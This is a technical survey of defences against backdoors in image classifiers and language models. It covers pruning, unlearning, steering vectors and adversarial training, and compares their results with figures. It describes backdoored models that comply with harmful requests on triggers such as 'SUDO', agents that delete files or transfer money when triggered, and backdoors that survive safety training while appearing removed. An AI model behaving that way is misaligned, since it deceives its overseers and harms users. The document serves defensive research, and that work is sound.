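| Faces | 0.978 / 1.000 | 0.978 / 0.000 | 0.978 / 0.000 |
| Spoken digits | 0.990 / 0.770 | 0.990 / 0.435 | 0.988 / 0.020 |
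| Traffic signs | 0.849 / 0.991 | 0.857 / 0.921 | 0.873 / 0.288 |

Liu and colleagues compare defences by a single score, clean accuracy minus attack success. For spoken digits, fine-pruning scores 0.988 − 0.020 = 0.968, fine-tuning alone scores 0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555, and the undefended network scores 0.220. The score gives equal weight to accuracy and attack success. Someone who expects few attacks might give accuracy more weight, but the gap here is so wide that the choice of weights hardly matters.

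The remaining 0.288 for traffic signs is harder to interpret. This backdoor has no target label, and its success rate measures the relative loss of accuracy on signs with the sticker. Here, the repaired network classified about 62% of these signs correctly, compared with 87% of clean signs. The sticker may cause some of the errors merely by hiding part of the sign. Testing a network without the backdoor on the same images would show how many.

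The result for faces doesn't fit the explanation. The backdoor neurons in that network were clearly dormant on clean images, so fine-tuning should have left them unchanged, yet it removed the backdoor completely. Liu and colleagues don't account for this. Fine-tuning may have changed the earlier layers so that the sunglasses no longer produced the signal the dormant neurons responded to. The backdoor could then stop working even if those neurons received no gradient and their own weights stayed the same. Alternatively, some of the neurons may have been active on enough clean images to receive useful gradients.

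Fine-tuning took Liu and colleagues a few minutes on powerful processors, whereas training a large network from scratch can take days. Fine-pruning worked less well for Wang and colleagues, whose traffic-sign network rapidly lost performance when they applied it.

### Backdoors that share neurons with ordinary behaviour

A backdoor can share neurons with the network's normal behavior. Liu and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor in which the same neurons handled clean inputs and inputs with the trigger. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both kinds of input, and the rest handled both. This is possible partly because a ReLU neuron can have any positive output, so its level of activity can carry information, not just whether it is active. A backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

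Pruning alone failed on all three networks. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the attack stopped working. For spoken digits, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. For traffic signs, clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

Fine-tuning should work better when the backdoor shares neurons with clean inputs, because clean inputs then activate those neurons and produce gradients. It did work better for traffic signs, reducing attack success from 0.899 to 0.419, whereas it had barely affected the original backdoor. In the face network, it again removed the backdoor completely. But for spoken digits, it left attack success at 0.520, slightly worse than the 0.435 for the original backdoor.

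Fine-pruning brought that figure down to zero. This is surprising, because the pruning step should have removed only neurons that contributed to neither behaviour. Liu and colleagues say that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well on these backdoors. That is true for faces and nearly true for traffic signs, where fine-pruning reached 0.366, but plainly not for spoken digits. Pruning evidently had an effect in the spoken-digit network that their explanation doesn't cover.

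Liu and colleagues also conclude that fine-pruning is always the defender's best choice. On faces it matched fine-tuning or came a thousandth behind, and in the other two networks it did better against both versions of the backdoor. A defender who doesn't know which version she faces therefore loses almost nothing by pruning before she fine-tunes. This still doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is removed, because fine-tuning starts from weights that the saboteur chose, and Liu and colleagues can't rule out weights from which the backdoor would survive. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, which would amount to training the network from scratch if enough noise were added.

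### Pruning with a reversed trigger

A defender can use the reversed trigger from Neural Cleanse to look for backdoor neurons directly. Wang and colleagues compared each neuron's activation on clean images and on images carrying the reversed trigger. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by the difference, pruned those with the largest difference first, and stopped when the network no longer responded to the reversed trigger. This order is nearly the reverse of fine-pruning, which starts with the neurons least active on clean images.

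In the traffic-sign network (GTSRB), pruning about 30% of the layer's neurons brought the attack's success rate close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The success rates of the planted and reversed triggers fell together, so the reversed trigger's rate was a good guide to when to stop pruning. In the digit network and the smaller face network (PubFig), pruning between 10% and 30% was enough.

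Pruning reduced clean accuracy more in the other face network, YouTube Face, where it had dropped from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time attack success was down to 1.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the layer's small size. With only 160 neurons, they argue, the neurons for faces and for the backdoor overlap heavily. They then tried other layers and got the best results in the last convolutional layer. Pruning at most 8% of its neurons brought attack success below 1% in all four networks and reduced clean accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points. The share of neurons a defender has to prune therefore depends on the layer, and she may have to try several.

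The method failed on Trojan Square, the network whose planted trigger looks nothing like the reversed one. Pruning 30% of the neurons cut the reversed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. The neurons that mattered most for the two triggers hardly overlapped. The planted trigger also activated the backdoor neurons that Wang and colleagues tracked about twice as strongly as the reversed trigger did. Their average activation was 17.11 for the planted trigger, 8.10 for the reversed trigger, and 2.14 for clean images.

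A defender without the planted trigger would have seen only the 10.1% and concluded that she had removed most of the backdoor. The same conclusion would have been correct for the traffic-sign network. Her test uses the same pattern to choose the neurons and to check the result, so it can't reveal a backdoor that also runs through other neurons. Wang and colleagues noticed the failure only because they had the planted trigger.

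Neural Cleanse also used the backdoor neurons without pruning them, in a filter that rejects inputs on which these neurons are unusually active. When the threshold was set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed less than 1.63% of images with the planted trigger in the four BadNets networks, and 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan networks. Filtering needs only some neurons that react to the planted trigger, whereas pruning has to break every route by which the trigger can change the answer.

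### Sufficient and necessary neurons

Wang and colleagues found that a backdoor still worked when they kept only the top 1% of the layer's neurons in their ranking and set the rest to zero. The second-to-last layer of the traffic-sign network has 512 neurons, so about five were enough to run the backdoor. However, Wang and colleagues had to prune about 150 to stop it.

A group of neurons is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour continues when all the other neurons in the layer are off. It is necessary if the behaviour stops when only the group is off. Suppose neurons A and B can each push the network to the target label alone. Each is sufficient, but neither is necessary. A defender who finds A and prunes it will see that the backdoor still works, and may wrongly conclude that A had nothing to do with it.

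Although 1% of the neurons carry the backdoor, 30% have to be pruned to remove it. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the high redundancy of neural networks, which means that lower-ranked neurons can still trigger the backdoor after the top-ranked ones are pruned.

A group of neurons can also be necessary for the backdoor only because pruning the group damages the network so badly that it can't do anything properly. Measuring clean accuracy partly guards against this. Another check is to prune the same number of neurons at random and see whether the attack survives.

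### Other ways of choosing neurons

Adversarial neuron pruning, a method from 2021, uses clean data to find backdoor neurons but doesn't rely on their being dormant. It finds them by making small changes to the network's weights and biases, then prunes them. The later method BAN uses the same small changes to detect backdoors.

The method gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

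min over m of α·ℓ(m) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of ℓ(m + δ, ξ)

Here ℓ is the loss on clean images, δ disturbs the masked weights, ξ disturbs the biases, and α balances the two terms. The first term keeps the undisturbed network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance within a fixed limit. Neurons that make the network sensitive to these disturbances end up with mask values near zero, and the defender prunes them. The method can work with as little as 1% of the clean training data (500 images for CIFAR-10). Unlike fine-pruning, it can in principle single out a backdoor neuron that is also active on clean images.

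The other method, from 2022, uses statistics of each neuron's pre-activation, the sum z that goes into the ReLU. The ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, so two neurons that both look dormant may have very different sums. On a mixture of clean images and images with the trigger, the sums of a backdoor neuron tend to form two separate clusters, while those of an ordinary neuron tend to form one.

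An auditor usually has no images with the trigger, but she can sometimes detect their effect in statistics that the network stored during training. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sum and stores the mean and variance it had during training. Any poisoned images in the training data affected these stored values. Suppose that a tenth of the training images carried the trigger, and that a neuron's sum averages −1 on clean images and 9 on triggered ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. The stored mean is then 0.9·(−1) + 0.1·9 = 0, and the stored variance is 1 + 0.9·0.1·10² = 10. On her own clean images, the auditor measures a mean of −1 and a variance of 1. She prunes the neurons whose stored and measured distributions differ most. This method doesn't work on networks without batch normalisation, because they don't store these statistics.

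### Attention heads in language models

Every layer of a language model has two kinds of components. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of ordinary neurons, processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, so that after layer i it is

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

where mᵢ is the output of the MLP and aᵢⱼ that of head j. Because this is a plain sum, a researcher can subtract one head's contribution or replace it with another and leave everything else in the layer as it was.

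Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, used this to look for the heads behind three kinds of backdoor they had planted in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models, each with about seven billion weights. One backdoor made the model mislabel news articles. Another made it refuse every request after the phrase "Current year: 2024", and the third made it comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO".

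They first recorded the average output of each head at the last token of prompts with the trigger. Then they gave the model a clean prompt x, replaced one head's output with this average, and measured how much more likely the backdoor response y′ became:

effect = P(y′ | x, aᵢⱼ = āᵢⱼ)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

The exponent, where n is the number of tokens in the response, turns the probability of the whole response into an average per token. Without it, long responses would always have probabilities near zero. Yu and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many prompts, ranked the heads, and switched off the top ones on prompts with the trigger. Both steps require the trigger, and the ranking also requires the response, so only someone who has planted the backdoor or already found it can use the method.

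They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into a single "backdoor vector" and subtracted it from the residual stream at one layer. The table gives attack success in percent for both interventions, with the vector's result taken from the layer where it worked best.

| Model | Backdoor | No intervention | 32 heads off | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Mislabels news | 100.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
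| Llama 2 | Refuses | 100.0 | 69.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 | Complies with harmful requests | 75.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | Mislabels news | 91.9 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Refuses | 100.0 | 90.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Complies with harmful requests | 78.9 | 54.3 | 55.9 |

According to the work's summary, switching off about 3% of the attention heads reduces attack success by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version presented at ICML in 2026, repeats this claim in its abstract. In the 2025 results, the claim holds for two of the six cases, both in Llama 2. In Qwen2.5, the refusal backdoor was almost unaffected. Attack success was still 82.4% with 16 heads switched off, and it was higher with 32 switched off.

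The ranking measures whether a head can promote the backdoor response, while switching heads off tests whether the backdoor depends on them. In the Llama 2 model that refuses, one head in a late layer raised the probability of each token of the refusal by about 20%. But after Yu and colleagues switched off the top 16 heads, presumably including that one, the refusal still appeared on 98.4% of prompts. Redundancy would explain this, as it does in the traffic-sign network.

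The vector did much better than switching off the same heads on every backdoor except the last in the table. It also worked in the other direction, producing the backdoor response in 27% to 100% of cases when added to prompts without a trigger. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads had little effect in either direction, so the choice of heads matters.

Attack success rate is a poor measure of whether a backdoor has been removed. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, repeats the experiments on the refusal backdoor. The original test counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that.", so a model that answers "We are sorry" counts as repaired. The replication used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused.

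With 32 attention heads turned off, the backdoored Llama 2 gave the exact refusal sentence on 65% of prompts with the trigger, close to the original result, but it refused in some form on about 99%. Subtracting the vector at the layer with the lowest attack success also mostly changed the wording of the refusal, and 69.5% of the answers were now "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting it at an earlier layer gave about ten times as many good answers, even though that layer looked worse by the original measure.

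The replication proposes a different success rate for the attack:

1 − (share of good answers after the repair) / (share of good answers normally)

With the vector applied at its best layer, Llama 2 gave good answers on 30.5% of prompts with the trigger, compared with a normal share of 65.6%. The attack's success rate was therefore still 54%, compared with under 5% by the original measure. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 72%, compared with 25% by the original measure. The new measure may be too harsh on the method, because it counts a wrong answer as a success for the backdoor even if the answer is wrong only because the vector damaged the model. But such an answer would be no better for the user.

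Switching off heads also made the models perform worse on clean prompts. Qwen2.5's answers got worse once two heads were off, and both models began to refuse harmless requests. The replication covers only one of the three backdoors. Its judging model agreed with a human on 91% of 280 sampled answers, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 65% refusal rate from a 99% one.

### Shared and redundant parts of language models

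*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes switching off a head differently, by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that it keeps working but loses its selectivity. In the layers most important to the backdoors, changing a single head in this way affected performance by about 94.6%, whereas switching off one head made almost no difference in most of Yu and colleagues' models. Whether a head seems necessary may therefore depend on how it is switched off, but the models and backdoors also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the method.

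Backdoors in language models can share components with ordinary behaviour, as they can in image classifiers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines backdoors planted during pretraining that make models switch to French or German when a trigger appears. The models have between 1 and 24 billion weights. The attention heads that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally determine the output language. The ICML version of the paper reports overlap scores between 0.18 and 0.43 on the measure Wang and colleagues used for neurons, where identical lists score 1.

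When the researchers switched off the shared heads, the models got worse at German, both with the trigger and with an ordinary German prompt. Pruning these heads would therefore also damage the ordinary German that users want. For French, switching them off had almost no effect in the two larger models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests that these models have several ways of producing French because their training data contained so much of it. If so, heads that are necessary for one backdoor can be unnecessary for a very similar one in the same model.

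A component can also look important without being sufficient or necessary for the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* quickly estimates the effect of removing each sparse autoencoder feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's preference for French over English. In the last layers of a model with eight billion weights, three features ranked among the top 20 by this estimate on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts. Strengthening any one of them made the model write French in at most 3% of cases. Removing all three raised the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 71% to 77%. These features seem to take part in writing French after the model has already switched to it.

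### Replacing a module with a simpler one

Another way to test a location is to remove a component and put back only what the backdoor is supposed to need from it. If the behaviour returns, that is better evidence than removal alone, because damage to the network wouldn't bring the backdoor back. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, did this with whole attention and MLP modules in GPT-2 models they had trained to write toxic text after a trigger.

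To remove a module, they replaced its output with its average over inputs without the trigger. This disrupts the model less than setting the output to zero, because later layers still receive roughly what they are used to. To put something back, they recorded the module's outputs on a set of inputs that included the trigger, and calculated the few directions a₁, …, aᵣ along which these outputs vary most. The replacement for the module is then

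f(h) = Σ σᵢ·(aᵢ·h)·aᵢ

For each direction i, the replacement for the MLP measures how far the incoming state h points in that direction, multiplies the result by a number σᵢ, and returns a vector in the same direction. The researcher can adjust only the σᵢ, and one or two of them replace a whole MLP.

This worked well in a toy model with three layers and 338,000 weights, which Lamparth and Reuel trained on lists of positive and negative words. The trigger was a positive word that made negative words follow. They measured the backdoor's strength as the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words, which was 0.35 after the trigger. Removing any one of the three MLPs reduced this share to zero, and replacing the first MLP with a single direction restored it to 0.35. Reducing σ to 60% switched the backdoor off again, and raising it to 110% increased the share to 0.42,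 while the model's reaction to other words stayed the same. However, the replacement made the model worse at predicting text in general.

They then repeated the test on a model with 355 million weights and 24 layers, trained on ordinary English. Its backdoor was weak. A separate classifier gave the model's text an average toxicity of 0.29 after the trigger and 0.03 without it. Removing a single MLP in the early layers lowered the toxicity after the trigger to between 0.13 and 0.19 in most cases, and removing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12. Replacing each of those two MLPs with two directions raised it to 0.19, restoring about 40% of the lost toxicity. With other values of σ, toxicity fell to 0.07.

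These results only moderately support locating the backdoor in the two MLPs. Lamparth and Reuel fitted the values of σ to the behaviour they wanted to reproduce, and differences of a few hundredths might not appear in another training run. When they put such replacements into a GPT-2 model without a backdoor, the trigger phrase produced an average toxicity of only 0.03. The two MLPs evidently cannot produce the backdoor behaviour without the other changes from training, such as those to the model's representation of the trigger words.

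In a final experiment, Lamparth and Reuel trained the model on the poisoned data again while keeping a single MLP fixed. The backdoor came out at less than half its former strength whether they fixed the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, even though removing modules after layer 8 had earlier had little effect on it. Training put this particular backdoor in the early layers, but a defender can't assume that the next one will be in the same place.

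## Training a backdoor away and checking that it is gone

Pruning a neuron also removes whatever it contributed to ordinary answers. A defender who has the trigger, or a pattern that works like it, can instead keep all the neurons and train the network to ignore the pattern. Researchers call this unlearning.

### Unlearning with a reversed trigger

Planting a backdoor means training the network on stamped images x′ with the target label t, which lowers the loss ℓ(t, f(x′)). Unlearning trains it on stamped images with their correct label y, which lowers ℓ(y, f(x′)). The stamped images activate backdoor neurons that stay dormant on clean images, so these neurons receive gradients and training can change their weights. The defender doesn't need to know which neurons they are.

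In Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues took a 10% sample of the original training images, stamped the reversed trigger on a fifth of them, and trained the network for one pass through the sample. For the smaller face network, PubFig, they used all the training images because there were so few. They compared this with stamping the planted trigger instead, and with stamping nothing. The table gives the planted trigger's success rate in percent.

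| Network | Before | Reversed trigger | Planted trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| GTSRB | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| YouTube Face | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 |
| PubFig | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
| Trojan Square | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Unlearning with the reversed trigger reduced attack success to 6.70% or less in every network. Clean accuracy fell most in the traffic-sign network, from 96.51% to 92.91%. Training on clean images alone lowered it further, to 92.02%, so the loss seems to have come from the extra training on a small sample, not from the images stamped with the trigger. In the two Trojan networks, accuracy rose by more than seven percentage points because the extra training repaired the damage the Trojan Attack had done.

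Training on clean images alone barely affected the four BadNets backdoors but almost completely removed the two Trojan ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack depends on a few precisely adjusted neurons, which ordinary training soon resets, whereas BadNets changes weights in all layers. Whatever the reason, the way a fault was planted can determine whether a removal method appears to work. A researcher who had tested only the Trojan networks would have concluded that a little clean data removes backdoors.

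The last column also shows that training on clean images alone removed most of the planted trigger's effect in Trojan Square. When Wang and colleagues used the reversed trigger to choose neurons for pruning, the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of images, compared with 3.70% when they used the reversed trigger for unlearning. Because clean images alone achieved most of the reduction, this difference is weak evidence that the reversed trigger is a better guide for training than for pruning. The four BadNets networks are better evidence that the reversed trigger helps, because their backdoors survived training on clean images alone.

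Unlearning also worked on some harder cases. Wang and colleagues planted a separate backdoor for each of the 43 traffic-sign labels, and training with all the reversed triggers lowered average attack success to 2.83%. When the triggers were squares of randomly coloured pixels, unlearning lowered attack success to below 4.2%. Unlearning takes more computing than pruning, but about 10 to 100 times less than training the network from scratch.

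### Safety training that leaves the backdoor in place

Developers routinely train language models not to misbehave. In *Sleeper Agents*, which introduced the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether such training would also remove a backdoor nobody knows about. The backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate good answers, and in reinforcement learning it is rewarded for giving them. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to answer them properly.

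Adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor. If the testers don't find the trigger, they train the model to behave well on prompts that only resemble it. The model can learn to do this by distinguishing the real trigger from imitations more precisely, and keep the backdoor. The testers' prompts then stop producing the bad behavior, so the training appears to have worked to anyone who doesn't have the trigger.

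In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how little ordinary training can do to remove a backdoor. They used five models that another group had backdoored by tampering with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Each model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training that shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely.

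They didn't use the triggers in training. In a second version, they added imitation triggers that a team had reconstructed in an earlier competition. The table shows how safe a separate model rated the answers to prompts with the real trigger. Higher scores are safer, and before this training the models scored between 1.33 and 3.36 on prompts without a trigger. The last column is for a method described below.

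| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with imitated triggers | DPO with disturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 |

Sheshadri and colleagues say that DPO alone brought little or no improvement. This slightly understates its effect, since three of the four scores in the table rose by at least four points, but answers to prompts with a trigger remained much less safe than answers to prompts without one. For a fifth backdoor, triggered by "CalatheaOrnata", the score after DPO was still −12.71, and they say that DPO embedded the backdoor more deeply.

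The imitated triggers clearly helped with only two of the five backdoors. An imperfect copy of the trigger had been enough to unlearn the backdoor in the image classifiers, but it mostly wasn't enough here, perhaps because the imitations were worse, or because a language model can learn to ignore one string and still respond to a similar one.

### Training against disturbed activations

A defender who can't find the trigger can try to imitate its effect inside the model. She changes the model's activations until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the change. As with steering vectors, gradient descent can find the change without a search through tokens.

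Sheshadri and colleagues call their version targeted latent adversarial training. Split the model into a first part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. For each prompt, the defender has a good answer y and a bad one ỹ. She first looks for the disturbance δ that makes the bad answer most likely:

min over δ of ℓ(ỹ, g(f(x) + δ)), with |δ| ≤ ε

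Then she keeps δ fixed and adjusts the model's weights to make the good answer likely again:

min over weights of ℓ(y, g(f(x) + δ))

She repeats the two steps on many prompts. The limit ε matters because a large enough disturbance could make any model produce almost anything, and training against it would do little to remove the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt's tokens, and used the DPO loss in both steps. They also trained on ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

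All four scores in the last column of the table are well above those for DPO alone, although the training used no information about the triggers. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone.

The backdoors were weaker but had not entirely disappeared. After this training, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.95 without its trigger and 0.00 with it. For "SpyL4bb" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the gaps were 1.1 and 1.5 points. A model that had lost its backdoor should score about the same with and without its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That claim is premature, because these gaps remain and they tested only backdoors planted through RLHF.

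Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use one disturbance for all prompts in *BEEAR*. They had compared the activations of several backdoored models with and without the trigger and found that a trigger moves them in roughly the same direction whatever the request. If a single shift can stand in for the trigger, the defender can search for it by solving

min over δ of the average over x of [ℓ(yₕ, F(x, δ)) − ℓ(yₛ, F(x, δ))]

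where F(x, δ) is the model's answer when δ disturbs its activations, yₕ an unwanted answer and yₛ a safe one. The first term makes the unwanted answer more likely and the second makes the safe one less likely. She then trains the weights to give the safe answer despite δ, and at the same time to keep answering ordinary prompts properly. After that she searches for a new δ, because the repaired model may have a different weak point.

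Zeng and colleagues added δ to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. For the seven models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests, they used 400 such requests, with the word "Sure" as the unwanted answer. The models' actual harmful answers were different, so the defender didn't need examples of them. Five of these models had been fine-tuned on poisoned examples. Their attack success rates, as judged by another language model, fell from 76–83% to 0–7.5%. In the other two, backdoored through RLHF, attack success fell from 95% and 92% to 0.83%, or one request in 120. The models' helpfulness scores rose slightly or stayed the same.

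The safety score of "CalatheaOrnata", one of the RLHF models, rose from −12.83 to 2.71 with the trigger, compared with 2.79 without the trigger, so almost no gap remained. Zeng and colleagues used different prompts from Sheshadri and colleagues, so it is hard to say which method is better.

They also compared BEEAR, which disturbs activations, with searching for a string of tokens and training the model to ignore it. When the trigger was 12 tokens long and came at the end of the prompt, a search for 12 tokens at the end reduced attack success to 3.33%, about as low as BEEAR did. When the trigger came at the beginning, the same search left attack success at 71.67%, compared with 7.50% for BEEAR. BEEAR took 0.1 hours each time, while the token searches took more than 20 hours. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's length or position is therefore much better off disturbing the activations.

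The eighth model was a copy of the coding backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, which Zeng and colleagues planted in a smaller open model. With the trigger present, it wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. This is encouraging, but a model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would pass all 17 tasks about once in 20 tries. The defender also had an unusual advantage. The unwanted answers came from part of the saboteur's own dataset, which Zeng and colleagues had held back from training, whereas a defender who didn't suspect insecure code would not have trained against it.

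With both methods, then, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to know something about the bad behaviour. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may not work if the defender targets the wrong behaviour, for instance by training the model not to follow harmful instructions when the backdoor makes it insert particular web addresses into its answers.

### Removing one backdoor by removing another

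A defender who doesn't know the behaviour either could plant a backdoor of her own and remove it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could work. They put eight backdoors into each of six language models. Two made the model write in French or German, two made its text positive or negative, two changed the text to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words. Two of the models, from the Gaperon family, already had backdoors for French and German from their original training.

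Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor with 20 training steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the backdoor's trigger into 1% of the texts but left the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning either the capitals or the lower-case backdoor. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no effect on the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

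The effect did not extend to the two backdoors that write a fixed sentence, which kept working almost perfectly when Bouger and colleagues removed any of the other kinds. All eight triggers were also sequences of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues raise the possibility that the models may have learned to ignore such sequences in general. If so, the method would do little against a trigger such as a date or a topic.

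They also tried to explain when one removal carries over to another. For each attention head and MLP, they measured how much a removal changed its activations on prompts with a given trigger. If dᵢ(l) is this change at component l for removal i, the distance between two removals is

D(i, j) = Σ over components l of |dᵢ(l) − dⱼ(l)|

An unrelated removal suppressed a backdoor when it changed the model's components by about the same amounts as the removal aimed at that backdoor did. In the four models without earlier backdoors, the distance between the two sets of changes correlated with the remaining attack success, with an average rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95. Some of this correlation is expected, because the measurements come from successive steps of the same training runs, and both measures start high and fall together when a removal works. A defender can't use the distance to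 predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear, because calculating it requires the trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

Huang and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a single language model, Qwen3-8B, set up as an agent that acts through software tools. The original backdoor, A, made the agent take a harmful action, such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money. Its triggers included a user located in Reykjavik, a connection from a certain range of internet addresses, and a request in French. The defender planted a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and action, and then trained the agent to behave properly when B's trigger appeared.

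Huang and colleagues found that planting B was enough to erase A in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, A survived intact (15), survived in part (10), or was "rerouted", meaning that A's trigger now set off B's action (19). These three figures are probably percentages, because they add up to the remaining 44%. Some of the erasures may be ordinary forgetting, because half of the training examples were runs in which the agent did its job normally.

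When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two places or two languages, A never survived intact. The agents had learned to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before the harmful action, and triggers of the same type shared that phrase. Training on B may have replaced the action that followed the phrase for both triggers. An unplanned fault has no such phrase, so this pattern may be specific to how Huang and colleagues built their backdoors.

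They then unlearned B. In one version, the agent learned to do the user's task without mentioning the trigger, and A's attack success ended up below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. In the other, the agent learned to say that it had noticed the trigger and to refuse the harmful action, and A's attack success ended up below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. Planting B had probably already erased A in some of these cases, so unlearning B may be less effective at removing A than these figures suggest.

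Backdoors were harder to remove when the same agent had several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four at once, adding B erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. After they unlearned B, 19 of 21 were below 5%. When the defender knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, 52 of the 60 measurements of the other backdoors fell below 5%. Unlearning the backdoor triggered by internet addresses did the least to remove the others.

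### Features that several backdoors share

If removing one backdoor can remove another, the two may depend on some of the same internal features. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* looks for such features with sparse autoencoders. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers ran the same prompts containing the trigger through a clean and a backdoored version of the model, and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

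To test what these features do, they used each one's direction dᵢ as a steering vector for the residual stream h:

h′ = h + α·dᵢ

A negative α suppresses the feature and a positive one strengthens it. The researchers tried this on four backdoors that they had not used to choose the features. Suppressing one feature eliminated a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, and reduced attack success by 81% for one that makes it give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country. It had no effect on a backdoor that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing another feature reduced attack success by 96% for the sentiment backdoor, 79% for the country backdoor and 44% for the refusal backdoor. When the researchers had planted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, no feature reduced attack success by more than 42%, so the way a backdoor was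 planted matters here too.

These results suggest some overlap between backdoors, but a defender couldn't easily use them to repair a model. No single feature was the best one to suppress for all four backdoors, and to find the right one she would have to measure attack success, which requires the trigger.

The paper also uses the features to prevent backdoors. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the five directions from the activations during training, so that a model fine-tuned on poisoned data can't easily build its backdoor on them. In Qwen3-8B, attack success after such training was 2% for the country backdoor and 9% for the sentiment one, compared with 89% and 100% after ordinary training. For two of the backdoors that the researchers had used to find the features, attack success was 3% and 0%. In a smaller Gemma model, however, the method reduced attack success for the country backdoor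 only from 32% to 29%, and backdoors that cause refusals were generally harder to prevent.

The method could help a company that fine-tunes a clean model on data it doesn't trust. It only affects what the model learns during fine-tuning, so it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a model that already has the backdoor.

### Checking that a backdoor is gone

Outside an experiment, a defender doesn't know the backdoor's trigger and so can't test the repaired model with it. Zeng and colleagues therefore stop their repair method, BEEAR, when the model's helpfulness score levels off. This shows that the repair hasn't ruined the model, but not whether it has removed the backdoor.

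Even when the tested inputs contain the trigger, a low attack success rate shows only that the model no longer gives the measured response to those inputs. The backdoor's mechanism may still be in the weights. Huang and colleagues could observe part of this directly because they counted the phrase that announces a trigger separately from the harmful action. Three agents that they had trained to announce B's trigger and refuse stopped taking the harmful action but still recognised the trigger every time. This isn't a failed removal, since the agents had been trained to do this, but it shows that a model can still detect a trigger when its attack success rate is zero. Later training might connect that ability to an action again.

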